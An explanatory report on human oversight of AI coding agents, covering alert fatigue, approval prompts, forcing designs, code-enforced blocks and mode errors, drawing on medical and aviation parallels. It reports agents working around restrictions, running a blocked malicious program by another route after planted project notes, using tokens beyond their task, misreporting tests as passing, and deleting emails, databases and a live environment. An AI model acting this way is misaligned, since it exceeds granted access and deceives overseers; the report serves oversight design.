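Habituation means that people respond less to a warning just because they have seen it many times. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Similarly, a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell found that computer users accept consent dialogs almost automatically when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. But habituation isn't inevitable. Ancker and colleagues found no decline over time in responses to six newly introduced reminders. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, and cautions against assuming that people ignore all warnings.

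Overload means people get more warnings at once than they can evaluate. Ancker and colleagues examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. The number of patients they saw made no difference, so the problem seems to be too many reminders in one visit rather than a heavy workload in general. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. But an influential earlier review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override.

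The remaining problem is a low base rate, meaning that very few warnings concern a real danger. People learn, correctly, that a warning usually means nothing. In Ancker and colleagues' data, acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. Repeats rarely contain anything new to the doctor, so the lower acceptance could reflect good judgment as much as fatigue. The causation could also run the other way, because the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who ignore reminders will see more repeats.

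The rarity of dangerous commands is probably a large part of the problem with coding agents. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If each prompt takes 16 seconds, about as long as people spent on a simple one in an experiment described below, a user would spend about four and a half hours reviewing harmless commands for each dangerous one. Few people would keep doing that for a tool they use to save time.

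People caught a far larger share of bad requests in tests where such requests were common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught two thirds of them. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions were oversteps, and people who saw all seven blocked 60% of them. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command per session and caught 14% of them. The tasks were very different, and Wauters' players knew they were hunting for threats, so the comparison only suggests that many people can recognise a bad command when they expect one.

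Players who expected threats also blocked a lot of legitimate work. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear files that the next build will recreate, 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

### Fewer prompts, with better information

The obvious remedy for pointless prompts is to remove them. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians there accepted 40% of the rest, compared with roughly a tenth at the two hospitals above. The sites differ in other ways, and even after the screening, about a third of the sampled overrides were inappropriate. Other hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a written reason for an override, or using software that learns which alerts to suppress. The evidence for these methods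 consists of single-site studies showing they are feasible.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by treating human attention as limited. If a guard sends a person five requests a day, the person will read each one carefully, but five hundred will use up the attention needed for the one dangerous request. The paper supports this with modelling, not tests on people.

A reviewer model could filter the commands so that the user is asked only about the ones it flags. If ten of 10,000 commands were dangerous, a reviewer with auto mode's miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4% would flag about eight of the dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. The user would see about 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be for a dangerous command.

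A user who catches 14% of dangerous commands while reviewing everything would stop one or two of the ten. If the same user reviewed only the flagged commands and caught 60% of the eight dangerous ones, as Yan's participants did when bad requests were common, they would stop about five. The harness could stop all eight by blocking every flagged command, but it would also needlessly refuse 40 others. Letting the user overrule the reviewer therefore makes sense mainly where needless refusals are very disruptive, or where the user has information that the reviewer lacks.

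Poor timing can also make a warning useless. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A prompt about deleting branches should probably appear when the agent has the list of branches ready, not while the user is asking about something else.

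Changing a warning's appearance specifically addresses habituation. Ancker and colleagues say it should work if repeated exposure dulls people's responses, but they found no such dulling with the new reminders. A new colour or layout might get a developer to look at the prompt again, but it wouldn't make dangerous commands more common or easier to understand.

The evidence is stronger for giving approvers better information. In Wauters' game, players most often missed the danger in `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The name suggests a harmless report, but the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players were under time pressure, and either didn't read the log or didn't connect it with the command.

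Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a prompt should contain. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four interfaces:

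| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last interface showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows, but not whether this broke the rule. People made fewer mistakes and took less time with it than with the log, although the difference in unsafe approvals could be chance (a 95% interval from 20 points fewer to 4 points more). Most of the improvement came from adding the facts. Stating the effect didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several files, where people approved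 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two interfaces.

The statements in this experiment were always correct, but in real use software has to work them out. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a user who has learned to rely on its summaries could easily approve the violations it misses. The better prompts also took twice as long to read, which would slow users down a lot if they appeared for every command but only a little if they appeared for a few.

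Zhong and colleagues go further by letting the user judge results instead of commands. Their filesystem, YoloFS, lets the agent work freely but holds its changes in a separate area until the user has seen what the agent added, altered or deleted. The agent can also see the effects of each command. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

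This replaces many prompts with one review of actual effects, which is closer to reviewing a plan or a diff than a shell command. It works only for changes that the filesystem can hold back. YoloFS still has to prompt the user before an agent reads a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. It also wouldn't protect the remote branches, which are on a server.

Teams that keep per-action approval can at least check whether people are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. It also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. A company could also insert an occasional harmless test prompt into real sessions, as Anthropic did in its study. This would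 measure attention directly and give people a reason to expect something bad, but it could also annoy them enough to switch the prompts off.

### Making people think before they approve

A different approach is cognitive forcing, which makes a person think before they can accept a computer's suggestion. For instance, the software may delay the suggestion or ask for the person's own answer first.

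In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing designs, which are meant to make people think about an AI's suggestion before accepting it. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who simply saw its suggestion with an explanation picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. People with a forcing design picked the suggested ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time.

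But people with no AI got those questions right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered only about half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about as well with forcing (57%) as with plain explanations (56%), and better than with no AI (42%).

People also found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking.

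Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, mentions work in which forcing made people rely on the computer more. The medical evidence on training people to make themselves deliberate is also mixed. Sherbino and colleagues' seminar had no detectable effect, but *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training on specific biases.

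*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent's checkpoint. Its 214 participants did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with deliberate errors. Before judging the result, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

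People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but no group required to do an extra step differed significantly from the people who did nothing extra. In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, looking for assumptions appeared to make people's feedback less accurate than doing nothing extra did. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted faulty work most often. These results only weakly support adding a reflective question to every plan.

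The results may be mixed partly because people think carefully only when it seems worth the effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. In its five studies of 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. Forcing a user to pause before approving an unreadable shell command doesn't make the command easier to check, so the user may just wait and then click "approve".

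For the branch-cleaning agent, this is a reason to ask a question the user can answer from what they already know. Before showing any command, the harness could list the branches, marked as local or remote, and ask which to delete. Code would then check the agent's command against the answer, as with the independent model call suggested earlier. The user would have to choose before seeing the agent's choice, as in some of the forcing designs, and couldn't answer with a reflexive "yes". None of these experiments tested such a prompt on an agent's commands. It would be tiresome for routine actions, so it would suit rare deletions that can't be undone.

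## Blocks enforced in code, and how they are got round

People often approve commands they haven't understood, and reviewer models sometimes read too much permission into a vague request. Fixed code avoids both mistakes because it doesn't interpret anything. If a team's server rejects every request to delete a branch, the branch-cleaning agent can't delete a remote branch there, even when the context strongly suggests that the user wanted it deleted. But the server also rejects deletions that the whole team wants.

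A team that wants every release tested before deployment can make the deployment tool block any release without proof that its tests passed. This is safer than telling the agent to run the tests, which it might not do, but it works only if the agent can't produce the proof itself. If the tool only requires a field that reads `tests_passed = true`, the agent can fill it in without running the tests.

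### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

In *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition*, the designer Donald Norman divides forcing functions into interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts.

An interlock makes people do things in the right order. For example, a washing machine's door stays shut until the water has drained. Similarly, an agent's deployment tool can be built so that it deploys code only if it receives a certificate from a separate test server. The agent can ask the server to run the tests, but it doesn't have the key needed to sign a certificate. The certificate should name the exact version of the code, because otherwise the agent could test one version and deploy another.

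A lock-in keeps someone from stopping too early, as when a word processor requires confirmation before closing an unsaved document. A harness could similarly reject an agent's final message while a website the agent took offline for maintenance is still down.

A lockout keeps people away from danger. Some buildings have a gate on the stairs to the basement, so that people fleeing a fire don't run past the exit. For the branch-cleaning agent, a lockout could be a server account without permission to delete anything.

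These features vary in strength. The word processor's warning has a "don't save" button, so it only slows people down. An interlock is only as reliable as the evidence it accepts. A lockout needs no evidence, which makes it the hardest to fool, but it can't allow exceptions even when there is a good reason.

### What a rule in code can express

AgentSpec, the rule-writing language by Wang and colleagues described earlier, also allows rules that make the agent re-examine what it has done. Such a rule runs every time, but the agent still decides the verdict.

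*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the records that tools hold. In one *τ-bench* case, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal. To block that refund, code has to look up how the customer paid, because the conversation may not contain that information.

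Their system, Agent-C, can look it up. It also handles rules about the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. In simplified form, that rule is:

```
before get_order_details(order):
    an earlier call must have found the customer's user ID
    that user must be the owner of the order
    the order must exist
```

Agent-C keeps a list of every tool call so far, with its inputs and results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the list and checks whether the list still obeys every rule. It does this with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the new call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back and change a single argument, but with commercial models it has to request a whole new call.

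On *τ-bench*, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of following the rules from 77.4% to 100% and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. Agents built on open-weight models followed them 37.8% of the time with no safeguards, 73.8% with a model reviewing their output, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

The 100% is close to guaranteed, because Agent-C blocks anything that breaks a rule as written. It doesn't show that the written rules cover everything the shop wants. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5, but Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent followed the policy. Some of that gain may come from tasks the agent previously finished by breaking a rule.

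Code can also block an action only on the basis of information available before the action runs. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. The precondition can stop a bad call, but the postcondition can only reveal one, since the results don't exist until the tool has run. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes the same problem with spending limits. The number of tokens a model call used is available only after the call ends, so a budget can't stop one very expensive call, only halt the agent before the next one.

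### A rules file and a gate

Many teams keep a page of instructions with their code for every coding agent to read. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared one such rules file with an enforced gate. Four coding agents did ordinary programming tasks. Three of them, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model), also did tasks that contained a temptation. All permission prompts were off.

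In one kind of task, a service refuses the agent's request, but the agent could finish the job through an older address marked "do not use". In another, the agent's access token doesn't work, a more powerful token is in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive admin command. In a third, text the agent reads tells it to send its token to an extra address. The gate was a simple filter in front of the service, with no model in it. It blocked and logged requests on a fixed list.

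The table shows how many runs out of 15 included a forbidden request:

| Temptation | No rules file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Unrelated file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address marked "do not use" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive command | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Agents sent forbidden requests in only five of the 90 runs with the gate, all of them OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. In one run, OpenCode requested the destructive command seven times before reporting that the gate had blocked it. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those.

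Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, in each case with the gate on and with it off. Because of a mistake in the script, the gate was on in all of those runs, and off only in runs with an unrelated file. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rules file reduces crossings when nothing enforces it. With 15 runs in each condition, it could have detected only a large effect anyway.

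One result does suggest that the rules file had some influence. OpenCode found a powerful token and used it in all five runs without the file, and in four of five with the unrelated file. With the rules file, which forbade this, OpenCode tried to use the token once and the gate blocked it, so the token never reached the service. If the file had no effect, a difference of five runs to none would occur less than 1% of the time. But this was one of many measures, and it involved only one agent.

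The gate performed perfectly partly because Dhuri had created the dangers and could list them all in advance. A team with a real system can list its production database and main branch, but probably not every request that could cause harm.

### Claims that a check was done

The most surprising result came from the ordinary programming tasks, where Dhuri checked the agents' work with hidden tests. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of them without the rules file and 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, though its work failed more than half of the hidden tests.

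The tests Codex had written did pass, so it hadn't made up its results. The rules file required an extra identifying key on any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment. Codex applied this rule to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned, and the hidden tests never sent such a key. The file also told agents to implement exactly what the task asked, so the two rules conflicted. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. All 11 reports came from four repositories, where later steps carried over the first misreading.

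In the 288 steps where Dhuri could read the commands, Claude Code and Codex always ran the tests before their final message. Other agents sometimes skip a required check or report one that they never carried out. Dhuri cites a collection of incidents reported on GitHub that lists fabricated success reports among the failures of coding agents.

An interlock has to guard against both problems. If the deployment tool relied on the agent's own test report, a fabricated report would get through. If it ran only the tests that the agent wrote, it would catch the fabrication but would still have accepted all 11 of Codex's mistaken steps. The test server should therefore run at least some tests that the agent did not write and cannot change.

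### What restrictions cost

Blocking dangerous actions usually blocks some useful ones too. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful work is lost. They gave 12 coding agents three attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Under the strictest policy, an agent had no administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only about 200 approved internet domains. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents learned of them only when a command failed.

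Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy, and without them the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The real losses are probably slightly smaller, because a few of the benchmark's checks rejected good solutions that an agent had installed in a permitted folder instead of the usual one.

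Agents rarely gave up when they hit a restriction. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the share of runs that ended early barely rose, from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

To trace the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each with the restrictions and 100 times each without. The restrictions roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. They read all 200 restricted runs and found that nearly all the extra cost came from the model building ways round the block, for instance by assembling a missing tool from its source code. These workarounds broke no rule, since the operating system would have stopped anything the policy forbade.

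A team can predict much of this loss before it deploys an agent. Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own solution to each task under the strict policy. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed and their costs rose by about 14%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose to about 2.6 times their original level.

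*Permission Denied* measures only the cost of restrictions, not whether they stop attacks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured both. They planted malicious material in 23 coding tasks and ran six harnesses, all with the same model, GLM-5.2. For each restriction, they compared how often the attacks had their intended effects with how many checks of the legitimate work passed:

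| Restriction | Attack effects, off → on | Legitimate checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| No access to outside networks | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Only listed commands allowed | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Listed commands forbidden | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| File access limited to certain folders | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

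Cutting off the network stopped nearly every attack, but it also made the agent fail at more legitimate work. Almost all the extra failures involved a connection that the task required, for instance to download software packages. A list of forbidden commands can only help if the harmful command is on it, but using one improved the agents' work, because some of the attacks had spoiled the files that the user asked for. Each restriction was tested on different tasks and attacks, so the table doesn't show that a list of forbidden commands is safer than a list of permitted ones.

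The effects also vary widely between products, which the averages don't show. Limiting file access reduced the attack effects in Codex CLI from 100% to zero but made no difference in Claude Code, where they stayed at 97.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that a setting works in one product because a similar one works in another. The setting may also be off by default. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 cases where a harness had one, but in 109 of these users had to switch it on themselves.

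Blocking a command doesn't necessarily protect what that command could reach. In one run, planted project notes described an unauthorised program as a required check. The harness blocked the program, but the agent finished its legitimate testing and then ran it by another, permitted route. The legitimate work passed every check, but all the attack's effects occurred too. The task didn't require the program, since the agent completed it in another run without it.

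### Hard stops in hospitals

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, puts a patient at much higher risk of bleeding. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to prevent this combination with what they called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, it blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

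The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either this block or the hospitals' usual response, which involved a pharmacist. Clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had to wait for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

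The board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians looked unethical. But the two drugs are sometimes the right choice together, for example for some people with HIV, and about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both. By the time Penn Medicine published its account, an order for the pair triggered a call from a pharmacist. Someone who knows about drugs and didn't write the prescription can allow exceptions that a fixed rule can't recognise.

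The wider evidence on hard stops is limited. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review, found that randomised trials supported alerts that interrupt the doctor but not passive ones. Powers and colleagues reviewed hard stops specifically in 2018. TechTarget reports that one study they covered said staff accepted its hard stops because they rarely appeared. The reviewers also warned that hard stops designed without user testing are more likely to have unintended consequences.

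Nurses have also got round a different kind of block, the barcode systems that hospitals use to check medicines. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software checks that they match the prescription. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 types of workaround by observing nurses, interviewing staff and analysing the systems' logs at five hospitals. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, on carts or on their own belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned medicines for several patients in advance and carried them round together.

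Most of the 31 causes of workarounds that Koppel and colleagues identified had little to do with carelessness. Wristbands were soaked, chewed or missing, medicine labels were torn, batteries failed, and some computer carts didn't fit into patients' rooms. A nurse might also not want to wake a sleeping patient. Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the over 300,000 doses logged. That includes doses where the barcode wouldn't scan, so it doesn't mean that one dose in ten was unsafe. The study lists errors that the workarounds could cause but doesn't measure how often those errors happened.

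The copied barcodes show a weakness that agents' interlocks can share. The scanner was meant to confirm that the nurse was with the right patient, but it could only confirm that someone had scanned the right barcode. Some hospitals also set up the software to require a second nurse to record a confirmation for high-risk medicines. Sometimes the second nurse confirmed without looking at the medicine, which left the same record as a real check.

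### What makes a workaround likely

The Dutch study *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* defines workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". That definition fits what many of the coding agents did. In both settings, workarounds are most likely when the check blocks legitimate work, another path leads to the same result, and people or agents are judged on whether they finish the task.

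These conditions follow from an agent's options after a refusal. It can stop and report the problem, ask for permission, or look for another path. If the block rarely affects legitimate work, the agent rarely has to choose. If no other path exists, looking for one only wastes time. And if reporting that the task is blocked counts as a good result, the agent has little to gain by looking for another path.

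The evidence fits this reasonably well. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, over 80% of the extra failures on possible tasks came from the 32 tasks where the policy had broken the usual solution. The benchmark gave no credit for stopping, and the agents almost never stopped. Nurses have to give medicines on time whether or not the scanner works. Developers who switch off permission prompts also have work to finish and an easy way to avoid the check.

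But agents don't always work around a block when the three conditions hold. When a service refused the request of Dhuri's agents, they could have finished the job through the older address, which was marked "do not use" in the documentation. They stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs. In *Permission Denied*, the operating system left workarounds open and nobody had forbidden them, while the planted notes in Zhu and colleagues' tasks recommended one. What an agent reads about a workaround therefore seems to affect whether it uses it, and a clear prohibition may prevent many workarounds even where nothing enforces it.

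Teams can address each of these conditions. They can give the agent a proper way to request an exception, as the hospitals did with the pharmacist, and test whether it can reach what they are protecting by other routes, which is more useful than testing whether one command fails. They can also accept "blocked, waiting for approval" as a finished task. Gloaguen and colleagues' coding agents left working code alone much more often once the instructions allowed it.

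An agent with harmful aims of its own would look for a way around a block even if the block didn't interfere with its assigned task, so it would be stopped only if there were no other path. Even then the barrier can fail, as network isolation did during security tests in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Logs of refused requests can help a team notice an agent that keeps trying, but they are hard to interpret. In *Permission Denied*, runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 refusals, even though the agents were only trying to finish ordinary programming tasks.

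## When people misjudge which checks are active

A block in code works whether or not anyone remembers it, but most other checkpoints depend partly on a person knowing which ones are on. People can get this wrong, as airline pilots did long before AI agents existed. A developer who expects the agent to ask before deleting a branch has little reason to watch it, so if the agent doesn't ask, nobody stops the deletion.

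### Automation surprise in the cockpit

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) draw on surveys, incident reports, simulator studies and earlier work with Charles Billings. An automation surprise happens when a crew believes the autopilot is set up to do one thing and it does another. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without a command just beforehand, the pilots don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

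Such a misunderstanding can begin with a mode error, in which someone gives a command that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares this to pressing the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player and switching off the television instead. It can also begin with an indirect mode change, in which the automation switches modes in response to conditions or to a command meant for something else. The pilot may not look for the change because they didn't ask for it.

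Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed while landing at San Francisco in July 2013, involved both. *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* and slides from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, give this sequence:

1. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude. The plane was below the altitude set on the autopilot, so it began to climb.
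2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which can control the plane's speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
3. The crew switched the flight directors, which display steering guidance, off and on again. Having both off at once would have made the autothrottle control speed again, but the two were never off together.
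4. At about 500 feet, the plane passed down through the correct approach path with its engines still at idle.
5. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the second pilot called out "speed" and added thrust, too late to prevent the crash.

About 99% of the people on board survived. According to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana said the pilots reasonably believed that the autothrottle would keep the plane fast enough. The NTSB blamed the crew for mishandling the descent and monitoring airspeed poorly. But it also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

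Woods and Sarter blame neither the pilot nor the machine alone, because a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that gives the same input different meanings. In their research, crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, often with little time left to recover. But a crew that watched its airspeed could have caught this problem without knowing anything about HOLD. Similarly, someone supervising an agent can watch what it changes as well as which mode it is in.

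### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, included "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, which had no effect, and then ran to her Mac mini to shut it down. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost and could not be recovered.

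According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary lost her instruction. This is likely but not proved. In the re-creation described earlier, the agent deleted emails only after compaction, so compaction can cause this failure. But Yue had also tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, and she wondered publicly whether she had missed one. To settle the question, someone would need to see the summary the agent was working from when it began deleting.

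If she is right, she couldn't have foreseen the problem from the weeks of good behaviour, because the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction and the agent could still read the instruction in all those sessions. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but it is an easy one to make. Her account fits the three conditions that Woods and Sarter describe: the agent acted without a fresh command, she thought a hold was in force, and nothing in her account suggests that the agent told her when the hold disappeared.

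Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule. That may help, because a saved note can survive compaction, but it is only a reminder. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls it a persistent error to think that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent. If Yue's agent had had read-only access to her email, she wouldn't have lost any messages when it lost the instruction.

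### Checks that change during ordinary use

The checks on an agent can also change when the software works exactly as designed. In Claude Code, the absence of a permission prompt has a different meaning in each mode:

| Mode | What it can mean when a command runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The command only reads information, or an earlier rule of the user's allows it |
| Auto mode | A reviewer model allowed it, or it belongs to a group that skips review |
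| Permission checks off | Nothing checked it |

The user sees the same thing in all three cases, which makes mode errors more likely. After Anthropic made auto mode the default, a user returning after a few months away could easily have taken the lack of prompts to mean the agent had done nothing risky.

Even less obviously, a standing approval can cause a switch to manual approval to remove a check. Suppose a developer once told Claude Code to allow every Python command. Auto mode ignores such a broad rule, so its reviewer checks those commands. The developer then switches to manual approval to be more careful while working on a live system. If the old rule is still in the settings, Python commands now run without any check.

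Agents can also inherit permissions from whoever started them. Wang and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro took on an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. Changes to the live system normally required approval from two people, but this access let the agent bypass that rule. It deleted and recreated the environment, taking an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Similarly, when helper agents take their parent's permission mode, a user who turns off prompts for one quick task could be turning them off for every helper that the task starts. Soldani warns that scheduled tasks in Claude Code run with every credential connected to the account and, where auto mode is available, with a model instead of a person approving their actions.

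Auto mode can also hand approval back to the user after three refusals in a row, and by then the user may not have looked at the session for an hour. Woods and Sarter call the cockpit version a bumpy transfer of control. An autopilot can silently compensate for ice on the wings until it reaches its limit, and then the crew takes over a plane that is already in trouble. Similarly, the first prompt a Claude Code user sees after several refusals probably deserves more attention than usual, but it may look like any other.

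Users can't easily keep up with all this by reading the documentation. Soldani checked Claude Code's documentation in August and again in November 2026. In those 12 weeks, Anthropic added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203. Many of those changes probably had nothing to do with permissions. But Soldani also lists 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that were wrong, incomplete or the reverse of the truth. Even people who try to stay informed may therefore have an outdated idea of what the software does.

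### What incident reports show

Wang and colleagues collected 695 public incidents from two databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. An incident can belong to more than one. They counted autonomy as high when the system took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed, which was the case in 242 incidents. Five of the 12 kinds are especially relevant here:

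| Failure | All incidents | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 | OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes |
| The user saw the problem but had no time to act | 60 | 54 | A Cursor agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
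| An attempt to stop it or hand over control failed | 42 | 17 | Yue's inbox |
| The user couldn't tell what it was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 | A folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared while Claude Cowork tidied a desktop |

The first row includes cases where users couldn't tell what the agent could access, which Wang and colleagues originally counted separately. In the Cursor incident, for example, the agent used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains. Approving its use would have sounded harmless, but the token also allowed the agent to destroy live data.

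These counts cover only failures that became public, so they don't measure how often failures happen. Failures of visibility may be underreported because a user who can't see what an agent did may never find out that something went wrong. Some of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants, such as an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 am until police unplugged it.

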